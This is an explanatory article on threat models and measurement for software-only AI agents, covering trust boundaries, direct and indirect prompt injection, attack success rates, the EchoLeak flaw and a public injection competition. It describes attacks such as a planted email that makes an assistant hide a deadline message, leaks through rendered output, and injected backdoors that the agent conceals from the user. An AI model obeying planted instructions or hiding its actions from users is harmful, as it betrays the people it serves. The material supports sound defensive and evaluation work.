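# Threat models for AI agents that act only through software interfaces

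## What a software-only agent is and what a threat model contains

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model works toward a goal by taking actions, observing the results and choosing what to do next. Many agents are software-only, meaning that all their inputs and outputs are digital data. For example, a coding agent reads files and runs commands, a browsing agent reads web pages and clicks links, and an office assistant reads email and drafts replies. Anyone who wants to interfere with such an agent has to get data to it. A doctored road sign can mislead a car's camera, but it does not reach a software-only agent directly.

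A threat model states what is worth protecting in a system, who might attack it, what those attackers can reach, what they know and what they want. Calling a system "secure" means little without one. Threat models matter more for agents than for chatbots. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 66 studies, points out that many failures of a standalone language model end with the text it generates, unless a person or another program acts on that text. In an agent, another program acts on the text, often within seconds and with nobody watching.

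### The agent and its loop

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, published a working definition of an agent system when it asked companies and researchers for advice on securing agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as having "at least one generative AI model" plus "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools", so that it can take "a range of discretionary actions". A tool here is any function the software can run at the model's request, such as a web search or a command to send a message. The actions are discretionary because the model's output, rather than a fixed script, determines which tool runs and when. NIST limited its request to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which excludes ordinary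 chatbots and programs that only look up documents to answer a question. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a joint document from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, repeats the definition almost word for word, with "SI" for "super intelligence" in place of "AI".

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the scaffolding software the harness and divides its work into two functions, building the model's context and interpreting its output. Suppose a user asks an email assistant whether a supplier has confirmed a delivery date. The harness first builds the context, which is everything the model will see at this step: the operator's standing instructions, the user's question, descriptions of the available tools and any relevant notes from memory. The model reads the context and outputs a request to search the mailbox for the supplier's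 name. The harness checks that the request is well formed, may block it or ask the user to confirm, and otherwise runs the search. The mail server returns messages, which the harness adds to the history. The loop then repeats with the longer context until the model produces a final answer.

Let τ be the history so far and ρ the agent's stored memory and installed add-ons. The harness builds the context c = φ(τ, ρ). The model generates an output y with probabilities that depend only on c. The harness turns y into an action a = ψ(y, τ, ρ), and the result becomes part of τ for the next round.

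The model's only input is c, so an attacker who cannot alter the model or the harness must put something into c. Only the harness can access the mailbox, so the damage an attacker can cause depends on what ψ lets through and which tools the harness can call. Because the history is used to build the next context, a hostile sentence that enters at the second step can still be in c at the ninth.

### Where data enters and who can write it

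Several channels feed the context. One more, the training data, shaped the model before the agent ever ran.

| Channel | What it carries | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | The task | The user, and anyone who has got hold of the user's account |
| Operator's instructions | Standing rules, often called the system prompt | The developer, or the company that runs the agent |
| Web pages, files and messages | Material the agent reads in order to do the task | Anyone who can publish a page, share a file or send an email |
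| Screenshots | A picture of whatever the screen displays | The owner of the site or program on screen, plus advertisers, commenters and others whose content appears there |
| Memory | Notes and facts from earlier sessions | The agent and its user and, at one remove, the author of anything the agent took notes on |
| Tool descriptions and results | What a tool does, and what it returned | The tool's maker, the service behind it, and the author of any text the tool fetches |
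| Other agents | Messages, and notes in shared storage | The operators of those agents, and anyone who has influenced them |
| Training data | The text and feedback from which the model learned | The developer, human annotators, and the authors of web pages the developer collected |

Most of the surprises are in the right-hand column. A stranger can write to an agent's memory without direct access to it if the agent summarizes the stranger's document into its notes. A search tool can work as its maker intended and still return a page that an attacker wrote. Training data can be exposed too. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve.

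In security engineering, a trust boundary is a point where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of a system. Baek and colleagues place the main boundaries between the agent and humans, other agents, tools and services, and the wider environment of pages and files. They place further boundaries at the infrastructure and the supply chain.

A threat model can keep the analysis manageable by giving the attacker one channel at a time. Ruan and colleagues assume that the attacker can change neither the model nor the harness, and they define four cases. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes the user's request. In indirect prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker controls something the agent reads, such as an email or a tool result. One of the other two cases starts with planted material already in the agent's memory, and the other starts with an add-on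 that someone has already compromised. This keeps the experiments clean, but tests of the last two cases don't measure how hard it would be to plant the material or compromise the add-on.

Real attacks may also cross more than one boundary. Baek and colleagues give the example of a malicious document that alters an agent's reasoning, persists in its memory and eventually triggers an unauthorized action. Labelling this as only a document attack or only a memory attack would leave out part of what happened, so they record the boundary an attack crosses separately from the part of the agent it affects and the kind of harm that results.

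### The five parts of a threat model

A usable threat model for an agent names an asset, an attacker, the attacker's access, the attacker's knowledge and the attacker's goal.

The asset is whatever would be harmful to lose. This includes stored data and the agent's authority to send messages in someone's name, spend money or change code. The attacker might be a stranger, a colleague, a software supplier or the agent's own user, and each starts with different access.

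NIST's taxonomy divides an attacker's access to generative models into four capabilities. With query access, an attacker can submit requests to the system. With resource control, they can modify documents or web pages that the model will take in while running. With training data control, they can insert or change some of the training examples, and with model control, they can change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. These capabilities match the table above fairly well, although the taxonomy has no separate capability for writing to memory or for posing as another agent.

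An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the system, including the model's parameters, through gray-box to black-box, where they know almost nothing. Knowledge and access vary independently. For example, someone may have a complete copy of an openly published model but be able to influence a particular agent only by sending it one email. Keeping a model secret offers only limited protection because, as NIST notes, some attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones.

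The goal is usually to violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means only people entitled to information can obtain it. Integrity means information and the system's behavior stay as authorized people intended. Availability means legitimate users can get timely and reliable service. US law defines a cybersecurity incident partly in these terms, in a passage that NIST, NSA and CISA quote. Machine-learning researchers often write "privacy" where other security specialists write "confidentiality".

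An attacker can violate an agent's integrity without altering any files, by redirecting the agent toward a different objective or getting it to misuse authority it legitimately holds. Baek and colleagues therefore treat the integrity of the agent's goal, of its stored knowledge and of its actions as separate properties. They observe that a series of individually permitted operations can produce a result nobody permitted, which checking each operation separately would miss.

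NIST adds a fourth goal for generative AI, misuse enablement, in which the attacker, often the user, tries to get around the owner's restrictions on the system's use.

This way of dividing the subject appears stable. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft successor to the taxonomy, is still organized by attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. The emphasis has changed, however. NIST (2026) announced the draft in November as focused on attacks against agentic systems, with a new index devoted to them.

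### The five parts filled in for an email assistant

Return to the assistant that looked up the delivery date, and suppose it can read the whole mailbox, open attached files and send messages.

The assets are the contents of the mailbox and the ability to write to other people in the user's name. The attacker is a stranger who knows the user's email address. They can only send an email, which counts as resource control in NIST's terms. They cannot change the user's question, the operator's instructions, the model or the harness. Their knowledge may start close to black-box, but if they can guess which product the user has, they can perhaps open their own account and study how the product behaves.

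The stranger's goal could be to breach any of the three properties. Getting the assistant to forward a private message would breach confidentiality. Getting it to report a false delivery date or send a reply the user never wanted would breach integrity. Trapping it in a long run of pointless searches would breach availability and cost the operator money.

This can happen without a break-in. The mail server correctly accepts the stranger's message. The message crosses the trust boundary later, when the assistant runs its search and the harness copies the results into the context.

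In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C sets an upper bound on the harm by assuming the attacker has direct access to every tool the system can call. For this email assistant, that means a stranger who can read the mailbox and send mail from it. Without the sending tool, the stranger loses the most direct way of getting private messages out but could still cause a misleading summary. If the attacker is instead a colleague who can edit a shared folder, the main concern becomes the files in that folder. Such small changes produce different threat models, so a test result for one email assistant may not carry over to another.

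### Instructions and data in one sequence

It is hard to make an assistant read email without ever following instructions in it, because of how language models process text. A model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates its output by repeatedly predicting the next one. The operator's rules, the user's question and the stranger's email are all part of the same sequence. A developer can put labels around the email, but the labels are also tokens, and nothing in the mechanism forces the model to follow them.

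NIST identifies this lack of separate channels as the source of many weaknesses in applications built on language models, and compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL code into an input such as a website form, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database as part of a command.

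David C accepts that the two look alike but considers the comparison dangerous, because SQL injection has a proper fix. With parameterized queries, the program sends the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database can never run the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix because they have no internal distinction between commands and input. Developers can train a model to prioritize real instructions or mark which text is data, but these methods only add a distinction on top of a technology that lacks one.

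David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the established term for a privileged program that a less privileged party can induce to act on its behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but in David C's view a language model is "inherently confusable", so the realistic aim is to reduce how often attacks work and how much harm they do.

The argument is persuasive that a model with no firm internal boundary can't be guaranteed to ignore planted instructions. Such a model might still follow them very rarely, and only testing can show how rarely. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal. David C also writes only that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated, which is weaker than a proof that it cannot be. The argument applies to the model but not to the harness, which is ordinary software. If the harness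 has no function for sending mail, no sequence of tokens will create one. Still, NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack security proofs of the kind that support parts of modern cryptography, so developers mostly adopt defenses because they appear to work in practice.

### Attacks on the agent and other kinds of harm

Only some of the risks from AI agents involve an attack on the agent. In its January request, NIST set aside flaws that agents share with other software, such as a weak login system, and sorted the remaining risks into three classes. The first is attacks through hostile data during training or use, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The second is models with a deliberately placed backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The third is models that nobody has tampered with but whose own behavior threatens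 confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example because they satisfy a goal as written but defeat its purpose.

A threat model needs an attacker, so it covers the first two classes and leaves the third to research on misaligned AI. It also leaves out crimes that people commit with an agent's help, on which NIST also did not seek comments. An agent that helps its user break into someone else's network endangers other people, but nobody has turned it against its user. If the user first has to defeat the operator's restrictions, the threat model covers that step, because it is an attack on the agent, but not what the user does afterward.

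NIST, NSA and CISA make a similar distinction for companies responding to incidents. They reserve the term "control incident" for significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning those that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. If an agent leaks a file because of a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor, they count the action as instructed, since an adversary directed it. The leaked file looks the same in either case, so investigators would need records of what the agent had read, and sometimes of how its model was trained, to tell which kind of incident occurred. Baek and colleagues draw the line slightly differently. Their survey includes deceptive model behavior that an adversary induced or implanted, as well as deceptive behavior that arose without an adversary but that an attacker could exploit.

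## How resistance to attack is measured

Developers and government institutes measure how often an agent follows planted instructions by putting it in a simulated office, web browser or code repository, planting attacks in the material it will read, and counting how many work. The resulting attack success rate can be below 1% or above 30% for the same agent on the same test, depending on what the testers count.

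### Attempts and scenarios

Most tests consist of scenarios that pair an ordinary task from an honest user, such as summarizing the day's email, with an attacker's goal, such as getting a copy of a private file. The attacker makes one or more attempts in each scenario. Testers can report the share of all attempts that succeeded, or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July 2026, reports attack success both per attempt and per scenario. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With extra safeguards off and extended thinking on (the model reasons at length before it acts), 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). The per-attempt rate better describes the risk from a stranger who plants one malicious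 file and doesn't try again, while the per-scenario rate matters more if an attacker can easily keep trying against the same target.

The share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios broken can rank systems in opposite orders. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 in a web browser without safeguards, 0.93% of attempts succeeded with extended thinking and 1.01% without it, so thinking looked slightly safer. But it looked worse by scenario, with 9 of 129 broken with thinking and 7 without it. Differences this small may well be due to chance, but someone who saw only one of the two measures could draw the wrong conclusion about which setting to use.

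Testers also have to decide which attempts to count, because an agent may finish its task without opening the page that contains the attack. In the browser test of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic divided the number of successful attacks by the number of attacks the model viewed. For Opus 5, it selected environments in which the model always views the attack. Both methods measure what the model does after reading an attack. A company that wants to know how many incidents to expect in a year would also need to know how often its agent will encounter an attack.

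These choices make it easy to compare numbers that measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give a medical analogy. If one group of patients had a two-year survival rate of 65% and another had a three-year rate of 40%, this would not show that the first group got the better treatment. They argue that equivalent mistakes are common in research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

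An attack success rate can be understood as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability is defined only once the testers specify what counts as success, which range of attack goals they are interested in, what conditions the attacker works under, and how they combine repeated attempts. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and both tests measure them accurately. A threat model already contains much of what the testers must specify, so a rate published without one is hard to interpret.

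### Repeated attempts

Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If an attacker makes k attempts, and each is independent of the others and has the same p, then all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. A low success rate per attempt is therefore little reassurance when attackers can easily repeat the attack and nobody notices the failures.

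The formula fits best when someone repeats one attack in one scenario against an agent that does not change. Repeating the attack can still help because language models usually choose their output partly at random, so an attack that fails on one run may work on the next. The formula becomes inaccurate if the attacker learns from failures, which raises p, or if the operator spots and blocks the attempts, which lowers it. It is also inaccurate when p differs between scenarios, which is a problem for nearly all published rates because they are averages over many scenarios.

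Anthropic tested Opus 5 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, drawn from a public competition. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within fifteen. If each attempt independently had a 0.2% chance of success, the rate within fifteen would be 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. Rounding can't explain the whole difference, since even 0.15%, the lowest one-attempt rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

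The gap is much larger for Opus 4.6. Anthropic tested it operating a computer through a graphical interface, by looking at the screen and clicking, with extended thinking and without safeguards. The attack success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200. The formula gives effectively 100% for 200 attempts and reaches 78.6% after only about eight.

Other published results follow the same pattern. The table includes two more models from the benchmark Anthropic used for Opus 5, along with Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, which the news site The Decoder reported.

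| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported rate | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 28 scenarios | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), 28 scenarios | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

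### Why the real rates rise more slowly

The formula overestimates the success rate because some scenarios are usually much more vulnerable than others. Suppose there are ten scenarios, nine in which attacks never work and one in which they work 20% of the time. The average success rate for one attempt is 2%, from which the formula predicts 26% for fifteen attempts. But an attack will almost certainly succeed in the weak scenario within fifteen attempts and never in the other nine, so the actual rate is just under 10%, and more attempts can't raise it above 10%.

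The same holds for any mixture of scenarios. Each additional attempt adds less than the one before, so the curve of 1 − (1 − p)^k against p bends downward. The average of the values on such a curve is never above the curve's value at the average p. Applying the formula to an average p therefore gives the right answer if all scenarios are equally vulnerable and too high an answer otherwise.

In one test of Opus 5, Anthropic's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 graphical-interface scenarios, or 2,800 in total. With thinking on and safeguards off, 0.54% of attempts (15) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the successes had been spread at random across the 14 scenarios, the attacker would probably have broken about nine of them.

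Something similar probably happened with Opus 4.6. All of the 200-attempt rates that Anthropic reported for the graphical interface are multiples of one fourteenth, so 78.6% appears to mean that attacks succeeded in 11 of 14 scenarios. Suppose that three scenarios were immune and that attempts in the other 11 succeeded 23% of the time on average. The one-attempt rate would then be about 18%, and 200 attempts would be more than enough to succeed in all 11. The real success rates surely varied more across scenarios. But this attacker could refine its attacks as it went, which should have raised the 200-attempt rate, so a few scenarios must have been very resistant to it.

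Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied the question in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using data from jailbreaks of several leading models with 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula implies. For most of the models, the average success rate across prompts rose much more slowly. The share of prompts still unbroken eventually fell roughly in proportion to k^−b, where k is the number of attempts and b is a constant that differs between models. If b were 0.5, for example, an attacker would need four times as many attempts to halve that share.

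They proved that this slow pattern appears only when enough prompts have a success probability close to zero. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, did not show the pattern, as the theory predicts. The attackers broke it on every prompt within the number of attempts they had, so no prompts with a near-zero success probability were left to slow the average down.

A one-attempt average is therefore not enough to reliably predict a many-attempt rate. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The average one-attempt rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the distribution of success across prompts changed greatly. Two configurations can therefore have the same one-attempt rate but quite different rates over fifty attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest first estimating the distribution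 of success probabilities, then simulating many attempts. On synthetic data, where they knew the right answer, this cut the error in estimating b by roughly a factor of ten compared with fitting a curve to the averages.

An average also mixes harms of very different sizes. *Technical Blog*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test with five malicious tasks. The mildest was sending an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient, and another was running a malicious program. The average success rate was 57% for one attempt and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times, while the formula would have given almost 100% for 25 attempts. Some tasks succeeded far more often than others. CAISI noted that an attack that steals a large amount of data deserves attention even if it rarely works, and that the malicious program was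 both likely to run and highly damaging.

When successful attacks are concentrated in a few scenarios, a developer could prevent most of them by fixing those scenarios. But users in those scenarios are more exposed, because an attacker who finds one that works can keep returning to it and ignore the others.

### What a zero means

When no attack in a test succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero, because a small test can easily miss a rare success. Suppose that attacks succeed with the same probability p in each of n independent scenarios. The chance of seeing no successes is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate. For small p, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

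In its browser test, Anthropic gave the attacker ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. None succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode, the company's strongest set of safeguards, turned on. By the statistical rule of three, that result is compatible with the same kind of attacker breaking up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios (3/129, or one in 43). Without the safeguards, the attacker broke 11 scenarios with thinking on and 15 with it off, so the zero result applies to the protected product and is little evidence about the model alone.

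The sample size n should be the 129 scenarios rather than the 1,290 attempts, because the ten attempts in each scenario share the same task, the same web page and whatever makes that page easy or hard to attack. They provide much less information than ten attempts in ten different scenarios, so the bound of 0.23% obtained by counting every attempt would be too low. Even 129 may be too high if many of the scenarios resemble one another.

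The bound also applies only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test. Strictly, it requires a random sample, but Anthropic picked its 129 environments by hand. The calculation also doesn't account for a stronger attacker. On an earlier version of the graphical-interface test, Anthropic had found that attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. The company then obtained a stronger attacker from Gray Swan. Against the same model and setting, the new attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

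### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test replays a fixed set of attacks. It takes little effort to run, and anyone can repeat it on a new model and get comparable numbers. Its weakness is that the attacks stay the same while models and attackers change. Developers may train their models, deliberately or not, to resist known attacks, and a real attacker whose method fails will look for another. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises their method in response to the particular model or safeguard being tested.

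An early test by CAISI, in January 2025, showed how much measured resistance can depend on the attacks used. CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich researchers that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. The model resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks better than most, and the strongest of them hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time.

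The team developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and measured the 81% on others, so the result did not come from tailoring attacks to the scored tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker need not know much about the setting. The model is long out of date, and neither figure describes agents people use today. But the test does show that a low score against old attacks did not predict the score against new ones.

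Many current tests fall between static and adaptive. The benchmark with 1,130 attacks is static. In the coding test of Opus 5, Anthropic used an attacker that had improved its methods against earlier models on the same 40 scenarios. This is a harder test than replaying a public list of attacks, but the attacker had not adapted to Opus 5 itself. In public competitions, people keep inventing new attacks against live models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends this as a way to keep up with real adversaries.

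Adaptive tests can exaggerate the danger in other ways. Anthropic notes that its attackers practice on the exact test scenarios and get many attempts at each, while real attackers usually don't know the details of their target agent and risk detection with each attempt. Anthropic also describes the Opus 4.6 graphical-interface scenarios as simplified, with attacks that the model could always find. The measured rate may therefore be higher than the rate in everyday use, but it is not an upper limit, because someone may devise a better attack.

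Tests of the same agent can produce very different results. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a test of Claude Code, its coding agent, that the company had commissioned from another firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. Later that month, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs as wunderwuzzi, reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that targeted attempts against the same model and mode had succeeded 60–80% of the time in a small sample.

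Both results can be correct. By the rule of three, the commissioned test is consistent with a success rate as high as about 4% in scenarios of the same kind. Its attacks were new to Opus 5 but had been developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, whereas Rehberger set out to defeat this particular system. A small sample can't establish the rate precisely, and one successful approach doesn't mean that most attacks would work, but it does show that 0.00% doesn't mean immunity.

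### How testers decide that an attack succeeded

To calculate any of these rates, a person or program must decide whether each attempt worked. Where possible, testers use a program that checks for a specific result, such as a changed file or a message sent to the wrong address. Anthropic used such a checker in its browser tests. Inspect Evals' *CodeIPI*, a test for coding agents in an open collection of AI evaluations, plants canaries in the agent's environment. These are fake secrets that make it easy to detect when an agent reads or reveals them. The agent has no outside network connection, so nothing can really leak.

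Programmed checks give the same answer every time, but they detect only what their author thought of. When an email assistant looks up a supplier's delivery date, a program can easily check whether the assistant forwarded a private message to a stranger. It would have more trouble recognizing a summary that is accurate in every sentence but leaves out a warning the user needed.

For outcomes like that, testers often use another language model as a judge, which reads the agent's output, and sometimes a record of its actions, and decides whether it meets a written definition of success. This method is more flexible but less reliable. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge's verdict from the one an ideal expert would reach, which the test is meant to estimate. Even a clear definition of success may not measure safety. They give the deliberately silly example of counting an attack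 as successful whenever the response contains the word "hibiscus", which any program could check perfectly but which has nothing to do with safety.

A judge's mistakes matter more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes. That hardly affects a one-attempt success rate of 20%. But if all 200 attempts at a scenario failed and the judge's mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. A single false success would lead testers to count the scenario as broken. An automated attacker that uses the same judge to pick its best attempt can make this worse, because it may pick an attempt that the judge wrongly marked as a success. Testers should therefore check the supposed success by hand or with a program before reporting that an attacker eventually broke a scenario.

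### Useful work

Testers need to report both how often attacks succeed and how much legitimate work the agent completes, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version of the framework that CAISI used, measures both.

It helps to run the same user tasks with and without an attack. The runs without an attack show whether a defense has made the agent worse at its job, and the runs with one show whether the agent can carry on after encountering a planted instruction. An agent that stops work whenever it sees something suspicious may protect the user's files, but it also lets a stranger halt the work by sending an email, which is an attack on availability.

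False alarms need testing too. CodeIPI has 10 harmless samples alongside 35 with attacks, and Inspect Evals reports no false positives for any model. But 10 samples are too few to rule out a high false-positive rate. For a single model run once on each, the exact upper bound is 26% (the approximation 3/n is too rough for so few samples), and a coding agent that raised false alarms at that rate would be very tiresome to use.

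A low attack success rate can also come from incompetence. A weak agent may follow the planted instructions but fail partway through a task that takes several steps. In CAISI's test, the attack that involved stealing a large amount of data had a low success rate, but the rate alone does not show whether the agent resisted the attack or tried to comply and failed. If it tried and failed, a more capable model could be easier to exploit, even if it is no more inclined to follow a stranger's instructions. Testers can distinguish the two cases by giving the agent the same steps as an ordinary request and checking whether it completes them.

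## Instructions hidden in text the agent reads

In a direct prompt injection, an agent's own user tries to override the higher-priority instructions of the developer or operator. For example, an airline might tell its customer service agent never to refund a certain kind of ticket, and a customer might write a message meant to make the agent ignore that rule. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider puts the instructions in something the agent reads.

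The two kinds usually have different victims. The airline loses money if its customer succeeds, while an indirect injection usually harms the user, who made an ordinary request and may never see the text that caused the harm.

Whether an injection is direct or indirect depends on who wrote the text, and the text's position in the context can be misleading. If a user copies a passage from a website into a request without noticing that it contains instructions, the injection is indirect even though it arrives in the user's message. This case is difficult for developers because the harness can label a tool result as outside material but can't tell which parts of a user's message came from somewhere else.

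Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, credit the distinction between direct and indirect prompt injection to two earlier papers, by Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro (2022) and by Kai Greshake and colleagues (2023). Greshake and colleagues introduced the indirect kind. They recognized that once an application fetches outside text for its model, an attacker can inject instructions without access to the application, by putting text where the application is likely to find it.

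### From a planted sentence to an action

In one scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The mailbox contains a fake marketing email from the attacker, with an instruction to mark another message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. As the assistant looks through the mailbox, the harness copies what it finds into the context, including the fake email. If the model treats the instruction as part of its task, it requests an ordinary mailbox function, which the harness runs because the user has allowed the assistant to manage the mailbox. The user gets a tidy summary without the contract message and misses the deadline.

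The attacker never has any permissions in the user's mailbox. The assistant acts with the user's permissions, so the mail server allows its requests.

After planting the text, the attacker still needs three things to happen. The agent has to read the text, the model has to follow it, and the harness has to let the resulting action through. Let r be the probability that the agent reads the text, f the probability that the model follows it after reading it, and a the probability that the harness then allows the action. The probability that one planted text does its harm is

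r × f × a

An assistant is unlikely to read an obscure web page, but it is likely to read an email if it summarizes every new message. Developers can train the model to follow planted instructions less often, and they can restrict its tools so that it can carry out fewer of them. If, hypothetically, an assistant reads 10% of planted texts, follows the instructions in 0.5% of those it reads, and runs in a harness that allows everything, one planted text in 2,000 succeeds. Those are poor odds for an attacker pursuing a single victim, but an attacker who sent the same email to 100,000 mailboxes could expect about 50 successes.

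Most published attack success rates estimate f alone.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search a company's email and documents. It became public in June 2025. The attacker only had to send an email to someone whose employer used Copilot. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes the flaw as a way to extract data with "zero user interaction". The recipient did not have to open the email or click on anything in it, but they did have to use Copilot, because the text planted in the email entered the context only when Copilot retrieved the email to answer one of their questions.

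At that point a stranger's email was in the same context as internal company material, which Copilot could read on the employee's behalf. Copilot's answer could cause the employee's software to contact an outside server automatically, and that request could carry internal information out of the company. This could leak anything Copilot was able to retrieve for that employee.

Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers, so customers had no update to install. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

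An assistant with no function for sending email can still leak data if displaying its answer causes a connection to an outside address. An estimate of the damage an agent could do should therefore consider both its tools and everything the surrounding software does with its output. A developer can close a route like this without making the model any less likely to follow planted instructions, so that likelihood needs to be measured separately.

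### A public competition

The largest published measurement comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition run by Gray Swan with $40,000 in prizes. Several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded.

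In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used text-based tools for tasks such as shopping, finance or controlling a house. In 15 it worked on code, and in the other 8 it operated a graphical interface through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began partway through a conversation, after an honest user had asked for something. Participants could write only in one designated place, such as a comment in a file or the body of an email. The agent then took a single turn, which could include several tool calls.

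The organizers chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's legitimate work. For example, a coding agent fixing a bug might add a backdoor to the program. An unrelated action would probably be easier for a model to recognize as suspicious, but the organizers did not vary how closely the action matched the task, so the paper doesn't show how much this matters.

Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and revise the attack before submitting it for judging. They saw the models under random names, so a model's reputation could not influence which one they attacked. Each model's attack success rate is the number of successful submissions divided by all attempts, including unsubmitted ones. The rate over the whole competition is about 3.2%, but it would be 12.8% if divided by only the 67,634 submissions.

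The rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 looks much less secure when the results are counted by scenario. Participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%, not counting the first 4 scenarios, which were a trial round. Both figures come from the same roughly 12,000 attempts. If participants had spread these evenly, at about 324 per scenario, and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken Opus 4.5 in about 30 scenarios. They did not spread their attempts evenly, but the gap between 30 and 13 suggests that Opus 4.5 had serious weaknesses in some scenarios and very few in others.

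Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and DeepSeek V3.1 in all 29 scenarios it faced. DeepSeek V3.1 faced fewer because it cannot process images.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a weak negative correlation (−0.31) that could easily be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones did have lower attack success rates, with 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. The paper's explanation is that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

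For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked. But they may not have been finding new weaknesses, because the organizers removed only exact duplicates, and a participant who found a working attack could keep scoring with slightly different versions of it.

### Attacks the user does not notice

To win, participants usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and give no sign in its final response that anything had gone wrong. Dziemian and colleagues included the second requirement because users tend to read only the final response. Most agents keep a record of their tool calls, but the records are often too long and complicated for a person to check.

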